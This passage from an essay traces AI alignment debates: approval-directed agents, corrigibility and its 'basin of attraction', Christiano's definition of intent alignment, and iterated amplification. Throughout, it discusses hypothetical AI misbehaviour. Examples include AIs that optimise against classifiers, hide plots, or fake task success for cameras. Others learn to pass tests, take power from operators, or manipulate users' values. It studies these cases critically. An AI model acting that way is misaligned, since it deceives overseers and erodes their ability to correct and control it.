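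The pseudo-genie belongs mostly on the safer side of this distinction, because it predicts ordinary responses. Christiano acknowledged that approval-directed agents might raise further concerns, and that his classifier might fail if the AI optimised its plans to get past it. He said such optimisation should "never ever happen". His argument about harmless errors is therefore fairly convincing for a system that does not optimise against its model of the user. But he had not yet shown how to build a powerful system of this kind, and Yudkowsky was right to ask for the whole design.

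Christiano reported another of Yudkowsky's objections. A machine that studies human behaviour might conclude that people take whatever action maximises expected utility, assign them a slightly wrong utility function, and predict that they would approve of something fatal because it scores highest. Christiano was unimpressed because he thought this prediction would be comically bad, though he accepted that the question was whether it would seem so only to other humans. Language models have since become good at this kind of prediction, and recognise that people would object to a plan that kills them. This supports Christiano on the easy cases, but it is little evidence about a search for plans whose danger people would not see.

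### "Paint all the cars pink"

A few months later, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, asked how to design a genie that people could safely tell to paint all the cars on Earth pink. It should not paint everything pink in case some things count as cars, or use cheap white paint under pink light. It should not shoot people who are standing in the way, or edit their brains so that nobody notices the new colour. If somebody presses the abort button while it is building tiny machines to do the painting, those machines must stop too.

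Yudkowsky wanted researchers to work on such requirements separately. Some would look for a safe measure of impact, for example, and others for ways to make an AI stop once it had done a task well enough. He returned to the story of the tank detector and suggested that a program should detect when several simple concepts fit its examples and ask its user which one they meant. This would partly solve the problem he had described in *Magical Categories*.

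Christiano answered in a comment beneath the list that an act-based agent would treat "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps its user would approve of. The agent would consider the number of pink cars, but also most of Yudkowsky's problems. People would reject plans with huge side effects, so the agent would learn to avoid such effects. Christiano wanted to turn almost all of these problems into learning problems before asking which of them needed special work.

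Christiano defended this order of work in several ways. How hard each part is to learn is an empirical question, on which he and Yudkowsky disagreed. Stating a vague philosophical problem as a learning task makes it precise, because success then means something like earning more reward in a particular environment. Future researchers will have better learning systems, so it makes sense to leave them the problems that learning might solve and work now on those it can't. Hand-coding also had a poor record compared with learning, and even reasoning about probabilities had begun to look like something that programs should learn for themselves.

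Christiano applied this plan to Yudkowsky's burrito example. Yudkowsky had wanted an AI that could learn from a few examples to make another burrito without adding botulinum toxin, even if nobody had thought to show it a poisoned one. Christiano felt "hopeless" about relying on the AI to extend people's concept of a burrito to new cases as they intended. But he thought people could instead specify the task by defining a burrito as whatever some real process for identifying burritos would accept, given enough time. An AI able to learn which items were definitely burritos would then earn high reward by making those, and nobody would need to program caution separately.

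This cleverly avoids the problem of conservative concepts, but it depends entirely on the identifier. Christiano said that building a good enough one would require solving several big research problems. Yudkowsky's page describes a related difficulty. One user shows objects to a camera while another presses a button for each strawberry, and the AI might learn to make the second user press the button rather than to find strawberries. Christiano's second definition deliberately makes the judge's verdict the target, so the judge has to be hard to fool.

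Christiano also retold a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn that illustrates the danger on a small scale. A robot that was supposed to put a block into a slot instead held it some distance away, where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot. As Christiano remembered it, the researchers fixed this by adding information about the position of the robot's joints, which they could do because they could see where the block was.

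In his reply on Arbital, Yudkowsky questioned whether people could test Christiano's assumption in time. If simple learning systems behaved badly, Christiano might say that better prediction would fix them, but even if he was right, the world might end first. If toy systems learned a concept perfectly, Yudkowsky might object that they had been tested on the same kind of problem they were trained on. Christiano might answer that a superintelligence would generalise better, but nobody would have tested the part of the assumption that mattered most. Yudkowsky also put more weight than Christiano did on understanding how a system works before relying on it. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

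So the two agreed on less than Christiano had hoped when he called the question empirical. Experiments can show how well a system learns under test conditions. Whether those results hold for a system that could overpower its testers is also an empirical question, but a wrong answer could be fatal.

Most researchers adopted Christiano's approach. In November 2016 he published an essay arguing that AGI might come from techniques broadly like existing ones, and that aligning such a system was therefore a natural priority. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) described this as more or less the standard way of thinking in AI safety, even if people had forgotten the original arguments. The approach's popularity owes a lot to the success of machine learning in general and does not resolve Yudkowsky's concern about testing.

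### The basin of attraction

If nobody can test the most important part in advance, it matters a great deal whether an AI will help people fix their mistakes. In *Corrigibility*, an essay of 10 June, Christiano (2017) argued that the right kind of AI would. He called an agent *corrigible* if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed, make better decisions and keep effective control. This is broader than the usual meaning. The reference entry on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Corrigibility*, defines a corrigible agent as one that does not interfere with people's attempts to correct it. The entry treats active help as a stronger form and leaves it out of the basic definition because people might not always want it.

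Omohundro had argued that almost any AI would protect its goals from change, and MIRI's researchers looked for modifications that would remove this incentive. Christiano thought act-based agents didn't need them. He reasoned that people prefer, in the short term, that their AI not resist correction, so an agent that serves their short-term preferences won't resist.

This only requires the agent to understand people well enough to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want the AI to lie to them. Christiano argued that recognising whether a plan would mislead somebody is easier than inventing a strategically deceptive plan, so an AI clever enough to invent one should also be able to predict the overseer's objection. He expected plenty of evidence on this before anyone built a superintelligence.

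He then argued that corrigibility would tend to improve. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so if the first agent has a distorted version of human values, its successors will inherit the distortion. But a corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. If the first agent is wrong about eight things, say, and each version helps people correct half of the remaining errors, its successors will be wrong about four, then two, then one.

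Christiano called this a broad *basin of attraction*, meaning a region of starting points that all lead towards the same place. People would only have to get the AI's values close enough to right for it to help them with the rest. He compared the usual picture of AI development to walking along a balance beam, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

The argument depends on why the agent accepts correction. Christiano said that an agent which accepts it only because it happens to share people's long-term values is not robustly corrigible, since a slight difference in values would make it an adversary. He also granted that some small changes to an AI's mind would take it out of the basin, so designers would have to find a kind of agent for which such changes were unlikely.

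He also set aside a large part of the problem. His argument mostly concerned situations like those the agent had met in training, and he did not claim that a learned predictor would be reliable in unfamiliar ones. To handle those, he looked to *adversarial training*, in which people search for inputs that make a system fail and then train it on them. An agent that learned to be corrigible could still stop being corrigible in an unfamiliar situation. He said that learned corrigibility did not adequately protect against this, so it did not answer Yudkowsky's concern about the pink cars.

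In a postscript, Christiano compared his view with Yudkowsky's. Both suspected that corrigibility had a fairly simple core. Yudkowsky held that people shouldn't rely on corrigibility unless they could state that core formally and check it themselves. An AI that seemed corrigible while it was less intelligent than people might later apply the same principle in extreme ways. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was picturing an AI that consulted an explicit principle. He hoped that people could instead supervise the individual steps of the AI's reasoning, so that corrigibility became part of how it thought. He believed researchers could already write code that was reasonably likely to work, "though not knowably".

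### Objections to the basin

An AI can change its overseer's preferences. Stuart Armstrong argued in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that helping people is hard to separate from steering them. He imagined a valet whose ageing employer wants to look through family photographs before writing his will. The valet can influence who inherits by putting certain pictures on top. If the employer asks the valet to teach him what makes a good charity, almost any lesson will shape what he comes to value. Armstrong concluded that an AI making powerful, long-term decisions would have to know what people really value before it could avoid manipulating them, and that corrigibility would add little once it knew.

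Christiano proposed asking the AI what it was trying to achieve in a conversation. If it admitted that it was trying to change his beliefs in a way he didn't endorse, he would tell it to stop, and it would have to lie or disobey to continue. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote about AI safety, described a case in which the AI neither lies nor disobeys. It honestly tells its user that, as far as it understands moral philosophy, they should probably value something they currently don't, and offers to explain the arguments on both sides. But it gives too much weight to some kinds of argument and is very persuasive. The user asks questions, notices nothing wrong and ends up convinced of something false.

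Dai asked which user the AI should be corrigible to. If it is the user before the conversation, there is no basin, because nothing pulls the AI back towards the user's original beliefs. If it is the current user, there may be a basin, but the AI can move it. Christiano chose the current user. He wanted the AI to affect people's values only in ways they wanted, and was not hoping for an AI that would prevent every moral error. He also suspected that AI would cause less unendorsed change in people's values than compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and other developments of the last few centuries had.

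Dai wanted an AI to be as competent at philosophy as at science and persuasion, which he did not consider a demand for perfection. Otherwise, he thought, small errors could grow into large changes in what people value. Christiano agreed that corrigibility does not solve this separate problem, and gave it a lower priority. This was a significant concession, because his essay had said that corrigibility eventually leads to aligned behaviour. Given Dai's example, the basin argument supports the more modest conclusion that people would keep control of their AI systems, though their own views might still go wrong.

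Max Harms, who runs a fund for research on corrigibility, accepted a version of the basin but not Christiano's way of reaching it. In 2024 he argued that people should not expect corrigibility to emerge from training an AI to satisfy their immediate preferences, and should instead make corrigibility the AI's only goal. He thought almost-corrigible systems might then help their makers improve them. But he also saw reasons to suspect that such systems would become less corrigible as they learned, and he did not know which tendency would be stronger.

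Harms's attempt at a mathematical definition of corrigibility failed, and even the informal idea has been hard to define. He once thought that a corrigible AI whose user dies should leave a note, finish any order it was carrying out and shut down. In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* (2026), he preferred that it stop acting but keep listening, because people can correct a mistaken AI more easily if it can still hear them. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), he did not consider any of the past year's publications a huge leap in understanding corrigibility. Christiano's argument can work with a rough definition, but Yudkowsky demanded one that people can check, and no one has yet produced it.

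Other researchers have asked whether a learned model of the overseer would work. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, who studies AI systems modelled on the brain, wrote *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. He rejected the methods Christiano hoped to use to train such agents but thought the underlying idea might still work. He compared it to a person who takes pride in being honest because someone they admire values honesty. They are unlikely to trick the person they admire into thinking they are honest, because they imagine that person disapproving as soon as they consider the plan. Byrnes left two problems open. The imagined overseer may come to differ from the real one, and it may be unable to judge an idea that the real overseer has never heard of.

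Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) focused on the reliability failures that Christiano had set aside. Gillen imagined engineers who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once they have fixed every leak they find, more tests on the lake won't help, and they need a theory of how waves, salt and rust will affect the ship. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals.

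Training can make things worse, because adding examples of bad behaviour may only teach the AI to pass the tests. An almost-corrigible AI may not be able to warn anyone, since it too can only guess what its motives will be after those changes. Gillen judged this route to AGI almost certain to fail. He based this on imagining many ways a design could pass every test and still go wrong, and acknowledged that such an exercise could exaggerate the risk.

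One reader asked why there could be no middle stage, in which the AI notices that its motives are changing and tells its developers while it still wants their help. Gillen agreed that this could sometimes happen, but he thought most changes would be too sudden. The reader replied that people often lose their religion gradually, with doubts along the way. Gillen accepted the comparison, in which the developers are like a pastor trying to notice the doubts in time.

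## The definition of April 2018

Early in 2018 Wei Dai told Christiano that he couldn't tell the difference between what Christiano meant by "corrigible" and "aligned", and asked which mistakes would stop an AI from being aligned. Christiano replied that an AI pursuing his long-term values might temporarily take power from him to expand faster or keep him safer, and that he would call such an AI aligned but not corrigible. He answered the question about mistakes in a short post on 7 April, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He defined an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do".

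Christiano called this definition "extremely imprecise". He expected it to correspond to some more exact concept, which might become clear only after researchers had made significant progress. Meanwhile, he wanted a name that would distinguish the problem of the AI's motives from everything else that could go wrong.

### An assistant who makes mistakes

Christiano compared A to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. If people built an AI that had the same relationship to its operator, he would say they had solved the alignment problem. The assistant closely resembles the well-motivated human he had used as a benchmark in the steering problem four years earlier.

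Such an assistant may still misunderstand an instruction or be mistaken about what H wants at a particular moment. They may know too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect, or too little about H to see that the side effect is bad. They may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. That mistake could be disastrous, so "aligned" in this sense does not mean "safe".

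Christiano attributed all these failures to insufficient knowledge or ability, which people discussing the definition came to call *competence*. An assistant who learned everything about H would make fewer mistakes and be a better assistant, but would be no more aligned. In his discussion with Dai, he contrasted honest mistakes with an AI that plots to kill everyone. Such an AI hides its plot because it knows that people don't want to die, so it can't be trying to do what they want. Bensinger's genie, which understood the wish but had some other goal, is unaligned for the same reason. These cases are easy, but critics have doubted that anyone can distinguish a mistake from a different goal in harder ones.

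The word "trying" is also hard to apply. It may have no meaning for a very simple system, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of a program that recognises handwritten digits. Christiano thought it was a mistake to say that a more capable AI is trying to achieve whatever objective its makers trained it on, since people are not trying to maximise the reproductive fitness that evolution optimised them for. By the same reasoning, an AI trained on H's approval is not necessarily trying to do what H wants.

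### Apples and oranges

Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on how "what H wants" is read. On the *de dicto* reading, A's aim is "whatever H wants", and buying apples is A's best attempt at it. On the *de re* reading, A would have to be aiming at the particular thing H wants, which is oranges, so A is not trying to do what H wants. Christiano intended the de dicto reading, on which A is aligned.

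The difference also matters when nothing has gone wrong yet. A second assistant, B, might bring H oranges because it likes delivering them, without caring what H thinks of them. B is trying to do what H wants on the de re reading but not on the de dicto reading. If H starts to prefer pears, A will buy pears as soon as it finds out, but B will keep bringing oranges. Christiano's 2017 essay on corrigibility had drawn a similar contrast between reasons for accepting correction.

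Christiano thought the de re reading would be defensible, but he liked it less because it would make alignment include many more problems, which he considered much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. Dai later objected to the sentence where Christiano said this more than to anything else in the post.

A could have asked H which fruit to buy. Christiano did not need a separate rule about this, because H also has preferences about how A finds out what H wants. An aligned A would consider how much the decision matters to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. As an invented example, suppose A is 80% sure that H wants apples, the annoyance of a question counts as one unit of harm to H, and the wrong fruit counts as four. The expected harm of guessing is then 0.2 × 4, or 0.8, which is less than the harm of asking, so A should buy apples.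 If H is allergic to apples and a mistake would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm of guessing is 20 and A should ask.

Teitelman decided how close a match DWIM needed before it could act without asking, but here the AI has to make that judgement, and it can get this wrong too. Christiano's example was an AI that doesn't understand when it is all right to interrupt H, and so never asks a question it should have asked. A more worrying case is an AI that is confidently wrong about H. It is still aligned by Christiano's definition, but it will see little reason to ask where it most needs to.

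Shah later thought this picture resembled *assistance games*, mathematical models in which a machine doesn't know a person's goals and learns about them by interacting with the person. In these models, the machine asks questions because the answers help it assist the person. Shah hoped that an aligned AI would gather information for the same reason, even without the models' assumption that the person has a single fixed goal.

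### Which thing is right

Christiano described alignment as the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing, and he excluded the problem of working out which thing is right. An aligned AI would try to work that out for itself and, like a person, might fail.

After publishing the post, Christiano tested how much the definition excluded by putting seven cases to Bensinger. In one, somebody credibly threatens to blow up the world, and the AI gives in although its operators would on reflection call this a mistake. In another, the AI accepts a risk of extinction that they would consider far too high. In a third, the AI is under pressure from competitors and doesn't fully understand consciousness, so it takes a chance and runs simulations that turn out to suffer terribly. Christiano did not count any of the seven as an alignment problem. He said that people would face these questions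 whether or not they built an AI, and that the techniques for answering them were probably unrelated to those for building an AI that won't kill everyone. But he said it probably would be a failure of alignment if an AI took control of the world away from people and then could never resolve such questions.

Another participant, who posted as zhukeepa, had classed all seven as alignment failures. He expected an AI that was trying to do the right thing to make some mistake of this kind unless it knew to check with people first. Christiano answered that knowing when to check is much easier than knowing what to do. He thought it might take incredible sophistication to tell which binding agreements are good, but very little to notice that an agreement constraining all your future behaviour is a big deal. This answer is reasonable for most of the seven cases, but works less well when the AI doesn't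 realise that anything important is at stake, such as when it fails to notice that a simulation can suffer.

### What "what H wants" leaves open

The definition replaces a long list of human values with three words, "what H wants", but Christiano did not present this as a way around the specification regress. He called those words "even more problematic" than "trying", and wrote that working out what they mean, and turning them into something that could guide an AI's behaviour, is part of the alignment problem. Without more clarity about this, he wrote, people would not be able to build an AI that tries to do what H wants.

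This seems to conflict with the end of the post, where Christiano says that alignment needs its own name to separate it from problems like "understanding what humans want". The two remarks are probably about different questions. The AI can find out whether H prefers apples or oranges without being told in advance. But it first needs to know whether "what H wants" means what H says, what H would choose on impulse, or what H would choose after a week's thought. It can't learn this by consulting what H wants, because it would already need to know which of the three to consult. This is the same regress as before, and Christiano left it for researchers to solve.

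Dai imagined a case in which H misunderstands his own values and wants A to do something harmful. He thought that if A did it, A would count as aligned by Christiano's definition but not by MIRI's, which requires an aligned system to reliably pursue beneficial goals. Christiano replied that by "want" he meant a "hard-to-define idealization" rather than anything narrow, and that for him a word like "truly" only added emphasis. He pointed out that in everyday English, people say an assistant has made a mistake if the assistant fails to mention something that would completely change their minds.

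Dai had either not picked this up from the post or had forgotten it, and he said that other readers would also be confused, since most people take "what H wants" to mean what H currently thinks he wants. A later reader asked how Christiano would define the idealisation, and pointed out that Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition had at least described one. If "want" is read in the narrow sense, Christiano's definition requires roughly the fourth level of Yudkowsky's do-what-I-mean hierarchy, where the AI does what its users know they mean. If it is read in a very idealised sense, the same wording requires something close to the sixth level, extrapolated volition.

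### Where the terms came from

Christiano did not use the phrase "do what I mean" in the post or mention Hibbard, Loosemore or Yudkowsky, so the link between the definition and those debates is partly a reconstruction. The strongest evidence for it is an earlier discussion with Yudkowsky on Arbital, where Christiano had already relied on the de dicto idea. The only evidence for a link to Hibbard and Loosemore is the similarity of their arguments to his.

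Christiano named only one predecessor, Bostrom. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests may differ. According to an Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies summary of his book, Bostrom thought that superintelligence would create two such problems. The first is between the sponsors of an AI project and the engineers they hire, and is familiar from other large projects. The second, which he called the control problem, is between people and the AI itself.

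Christiano followed this usage at first. In *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (2016), he used "control" for getting AI systems to attempt the right thing, and "value alignment" for the narrower problem of building AI that shares human preferences. His 2018 sense of "alignment" is close to his 2016 sense of "control". But he noted that the control problem is about coping with an AI that might have different preferences from its operator, for example by locking it in a very secure box. Boxing doesn't count as alignment, which means avoiding that difference in preferences in the first place.

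Christiano changed his terms because of an email thread that Bensinger started in 2017 among about a dozen people who often used the word "alignment". Bensinger disliked "control" and proposed "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem, later clarifying that he meant the second principal-agent problem. He wanted a term that let people discuss engineering questions without being drawn into arguments about bad actors or moral philosophy. Christiano had no strong feelings about the name and went along with the group. He reasoned that if the agent is trying to do what the principal wants, the principal-agent problem is solved. He later thought he had partly misunderstood what Bensinger intended.

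The definition may include so little about H partly because the problem was borrowed from economics. In the usual principal-agent problem, the principal knows well enough what they want, and the difficulty is getting the agent to do it. Participants in the "do what I mean" debates had mostly worried about the case where nobody can say precisely what the principal wants.

According to Bensinger, MIRI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the term "AI alignment" together, and MIRI wanted it as a neutral replacement for "Friendly AI", which sounded as if the whole problem was giving an AI good values. Yudkowsky's page on Arbital defined alignment very broadly, as the study of how to develop advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". Christiano at first thought this page was more recent than his own usage, but he agreed that the broad usage came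 first after Dai produced evidence of an edit from January 2017.

He still thought it was a bad definition. Almost everyone who works on AI believes their work makes good outcomes more likely, so almost all AI work would count as alignment, including work that only makes AI more capable. Bensinger defended the broad concept under the name "outcome alignment", because it keeps researchers thinking about the results they want. Both complaints seem right, because the broad definition doesn't pick out a research problem and things can go badly even when the narrow one is satisfied.

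### De dicto, and then "intent"

The clarification about apples and oranges came directly out of Christiano's discussion with Dai. Dai had asked about an AI that commits "mindcrime" (harming minds that exist only inside its own computations) because it has failed to infer that its user would object. Dai at first thought that such an AI is trying to do something its user doesn't want. Christiano agreed that his wording was ambiguous, said that he meant it de dicto, and wished for a clearer way to express this. They then talked offline, and Christiano wrote the post to summarise what came out of that conversation.

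Dai had also asked for a more formal definition, and suggested calling an AI "X% aligned" if, given unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that unlimited computing power would remove most of the difficulties that people want "alignment" to cover. An AI's imperfect model of its user, for instance, matters a great deal in practice but would not matter with unlimited computing power. He was willing to call Dai's concept something like "asymptotic alignment". He thought that an exact definition was less important than progress on the problem, and would be easier to find afterwards. Dai replied that it is hard to contribute to somebody's research when you are unsure what their words mean.

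The post does not use the name "intent alignment". In December 2018, *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) still quoted Christiano's sentence as a definition of "AI alignment", one of the simplest to have gained "a decent amount of traction". By March 2019 Christiano was using "intent alignment", in an essay about what would happen if people failed to solve the problem. Dai recalls that Christiano switched to this name after their discussion about the two meanings, which fits these dates.

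The name then spread through Christiano's talks. *AI alignment landscape* presents his 2019 talk, which treated intent alignment as one part of "making AI go well". The published version, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), separates intent alignment from competence, on the grounds that AI systems may become more competent over time while the problem of their motives remains. An online textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, credits the term to Christiano's 2018 post and reports that researchers who say "alignment" most often mean intent alignment.

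### Shah's two ways of dividing the problem

The post reached a wider audience in November 2018, when the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, republished it. Shah wrote a comment there that several readers praised for making the idea clearer. He said the goal is an AI that does what people want, and that there are two ways to divide up the work.

One approach is to define the behaviour people want and then work out how to produce it. Shah called this the *definition-optimisation* decomposition. Researchers who follow it look for a utility function that captures human values, and then for a machine that can safely maximise it. Shah drew a second approach from Christiano's post, the *motivation-competence* decomposition, in which researchers first build an AI that is trying to do what people want, and then make it competent enough to succeed.

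Shah preferred the second approach for several reasons. People already seem to manage the motivation part. He could easily imagine a person who was trying to help him, but not one who could write down the best behaviour for his goals or carry it out perfectly. The second approach also allows for conversation between an AI and its users, which is awkward to include if somebody has to finish the definition first. Finally, researchers had long studied utility maximisers and had found many negative results and few positive ones.

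His most important reason concerned the effects of small errors. If the definition is slightly wrong, a powerful optimiser may find an outcome that scores very well but is terrible, as the machine that maximised the formula B001 did. Shah expected most mistakes by a well-motivated AI to be small. He thought a slightly worse motive might not matter much either, because of something like Christiano's basin of attraction, though he admitted that this depends on what "slightly worse" means.

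He also listed the disadvantages. Motivation and competence are informal ideas, whereas utility maximisers have a mathematical theory. Few people had worked this way, so nobody knew whether it would produce useful results. Many researchers would say that any sufficiently intelligent system behaves like a utility maximiser in the end, in which case the old problems return. That argument did not convince Shah.

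Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, doubted that well-meant mistakes would stay small. She described an AI that comes to believe it is inside a simulation run by a hostile superintelligence. It takes an irreversible step because it thinks its user would approve, and the step is catastrophic in the real world. She wanted a proof that would cover such cases too. Shah thought that the case was possible but not very likely, and that a wrong motive was the more probable cause of disaster.

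Shah explained his priorities with an analogy. Someone will flip a fair coin 21 times, and you have to say whether there were more heads than tails without seeing the coin. Machine A is easy to build but misreports each flip with a probability of 1%. Machine B is perfect, but there is only a 50% chance that you will finish it in time. Machine A gives the right answer about 97% of the time, because a single error changes the result only when the count is very close. If you plan on Machine B and guess when it isn't ready, you will be right 75% of the time. Shah chose these figures to illustrate his point, and Kosoy could choose others, but they show how an imperfect method that people can finish might be a better bet than a perfect one that they may not finish.

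Dai raised a different problem: motivation and competence might not be separable. A good utility function can be put into stronger and stronger optimisers. But if somebody solves the motivation problem by building a perfect imitation of a helpful person, there is no obvious way to transfer that solution to a more competent machine. They could give the imitation a superintelligent question-answering system to consult, but the imitation might carelessly ask a question that sets off a dangerous search and destroys the world. Dai asked whether this would be a failure of motivation or of competence.

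Shah first called it a failure of competence, because the imitation neither wanted nor expected the result. When Dai asked about the two machines taken together, Shah said that they had no single motivation and that he wouldn't apply the idea to them. Christiano was willing to apply it, and said that the combination is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. Shah largely came to agree. Dai noticed that this view makes alignment depend on the situation as well as the machine, so the same AI could be aligned at one time and not at another.

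### Dai's objection about urgency

Dai liked Shah's comment and agreed with most of it. He mainly objected that problems he considered crucial and urgent had moved from "alignment" to "competence", which implied that they mattered less. He was thinking especially of AI that damages people's values while honestly trying to help.

He described several ways this could happen. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and human judgement may have the same weakness. A helpful AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It could offer them pleasures even harder to resist than video games or social media. While looking for ways to improve the world, it could come across options that people find wonderful only because of some flaw in how they evaluate things. Or it could talk them into false moral views, as in his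 example of the honest but persuasive AI. In each case the AI stays aligned by Christiano's definition.

Christiano agreed that the problem was real but thought it deserved its own name and separate study. He said his reasons for putting alignment first were "entirely quantitative". He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 years, measured by how much people had lived through. He guessed that in those scenarios alignment failures would destroy about 20% of the value of the future. A third of 20% is a little under 7%, or roughly 0.3% a year. He guessed that work on how society's values change would be perhaps a tenth as cost-effective.

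Dai thought the two risks were about equally large, but he pointed out that even a tenfold difference would not justify the way people were dividing their efforts. He estimated that about 20 researchers were working full time on AI motivation. A tenfold difference would then imply at least two working on the corruption of values, and he knew of none. Christiano said ten to one sounded about right to him. They were therefore much closer on how to divide the work than their estimates of the risks suggest.

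Christiano also conceded that it is bad to use a definition to decide which research matters, and that he shouldn't have written that the excluded problems were "much less urgent". He later considered softening the language but decided that it basically reflected what he meant, and the sentence is still in the post.

Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai answered that this is easy to realise but hard to do. Whether an action is high-impact depends on what matters, and somebody who is very unsure of their values could regard almost anything as irreversible. Alex Turner, who studied ways of measuring impact, disagreed. In his experiments, an AI behaved cautiously when he penalised it for changing its ability to achieve even randomly chosen goals, so it might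 not need to know people's values to recognise a large effect. That helps with drastic actions, but it is less clear that it would help with a persuasive conversation, in which the only large effect is on somebody's opinions.

Dai also asked Shah to think of a human being as a badly designed AI, with confused goals and many security holes, that has passed its safety tests only under a very narrow range of conditions. An AI that keeps asking a person to approve unfamiliar plans could corrupt that person just by asking. Shah thought people could avoid this by giving AI more to do only gradually and treating anything with large effects very cautiously. He expected that operators who agreed these questions needed solving would probably solve them together with their AI, but he was very pessimistic that an AI would solve them for operators who didn't care. He thought the remedy in that case was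 to persuade people and agree on rules, and that technical research was unlikely to provide it.

Dai asked why this wasn't equally an argument against working on motivation, since people could also agree to stop building AI until they had solved that. Shah answered that AI development was already under way and hard to interrupt, while people could still set rules for technologies that didn't exist yet. Dai doubted they would manage it, and suggested technical work that might help if they didn't, such as making AI good enough at philosophy to tell a user whether a moral argument was sound or just very persuasive.

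Christiano thought the problem was manageable because, he argued, people no longer have to keep up with a changing world once AI systems are aligned. In the extreme case, somebody could live in seclusion, think and mature at their own pace, and take control of their resources when they were ready. He thought the main obstacle was that most people don't care how their values change. Dai drew the opposite conclusion from this. He argued that if most users don't care, the designers of AI systems have more influence over what happens to users' values, and a few designers are easier to convince than everybody else.

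Neither of them had much more than intuition behind their numbers, and Christiano was still worried when Daniel Filan interviewed him for a podcast in December 2021. He still thought most often about alignment, and guessed that the risk of failing at it made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. When Filan asked about other dangers from AI, the one that scared Christiano most was close to the one Dai had described. People are gradually working out what they want and how to live together, and AI could change the course of that process by doing much of the thinking. Christiano said that if a world with AI and a world without it reached different conclusions about what is good, he wouldn't know which was right. People who had taken a bad path would by then be happy with it, and there would be nobody outside to tell them to try again.

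## Training and oversight in place of a written specification

Christiano's definition left researchers to work out the meaning of "what H wants", but he expected people to convey it by judging what the AI did rather than by writing it into a program. In the basic loop, the AI acts, and an overseer scores the action or says which of two actions is better. A training process then adjusts the numbers inside the network to make actions the overseer approves of more likely.

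Suppose an AI answers email for a shop, and a customer whose lamp arrived broken writes, "Can you send me another one?" The overseer compares two possible replies and prefers the one that offers a free replacement to the one that offers to sell her another lamp. After many such comparisons, the AI gets better at recognizing what customers want, including in messages nobody has rated, even though no programmer has defined "another one".

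The overseer doesn't have to review every action. In one version that Christiano worked out before 2018, a person reviews only a small random share of the AI's actions, for example one in a thousand, and scores each from −1 to 1. The AI chooses every action as though it were going to be scored.

Training and oversight can replace a written specification only as long as the person overseeing the AI can tell a good action from a bad one. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an interview from his time at OpenAI, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can reject whatever they don't understand and permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them.

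### Iterated amplification

Christiano wanted the overseer to become more capable along with the AI. His scheme, *iterated amplification*, goes roughly like this:

1. A person, H, answers questions without help, and a network learns to imitate the answers. This is the first assistant, A_1.
2. H takes on harder questions by splitting each one into parts, giving the parts to copies of A_1 and combining what they say.
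3. A second assistant, A_2, learns to give H's combined answers directly, without splitting the question.
4. H uses copies of A_2 to answer still harder questions, which produces the training data for A_3, and so on.

In general, a human H and several copies of the model A_n produce the answers that the next model, A_(n+1), learns from. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one version, which repeatedly trains a model M to imitate Amp(M), a human who answers a question with access to M.

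Suppose a city must choose between two tram lines. H asks one copy of the assistant how many people would use each line, another what each would cost, and a third who would be badly served. In this example, they answer that line A would carry 20,000 passengers a day for $400 million, that line B would carry 15,000 for $250 million, and that only line B would reach a district with no other public transport. Line A would cost $20,000 per daily passenger and line B about $16,700. H decides that the saving and the isolated district matter more than the extra passengers, and recommends line B. The next assistant learns to give that recommendation itself.

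H never stated how much an isolated district is worth, so the assistant has to learn this from how H combines the answers, in this case and many others. It therefore learns what H is aiming for while it learns to do the work. In the older picture, somebody specified the goal first and then built a machine to pursue it.

If H asks three questions each time, A_1 stands in for one person, A_2 for a team of four (H and three helpers), and A_3 for a team of 13. A_10 would stand in for 29,524 people. No such team ever meets, and the assistant may reach its answers quite differently from the way a team would. The team also doesn't have to be efficient, because the answers from H and ten copies are worth learning from if they are even slightly better than one copy's.

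Christiano hoped that the process would keep the overseer smarter than the AI in training and would preserve alignment at every step. Preserving alignment has two requirements. First, H and a group of well-motivated assistants must together be trying to do what H wants. The combination can fail at this even when no part of it means harm, as in Dai's example of a helpful imitation that carelessly asks a dangerous question. Second, the next assistant must acquire the group's motive as well as its answers. By the end H would have very little to do, because copies of the AI would be overseeing their own successor. An assistant with a bad motive could then pass it on.

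*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes one safeguard in which the amplified overseer also inspects the model whenever training changes it. If Christiano is right that a corrigible AI helps people repair its faults, corrigibility would help too.

### Five toy tasks

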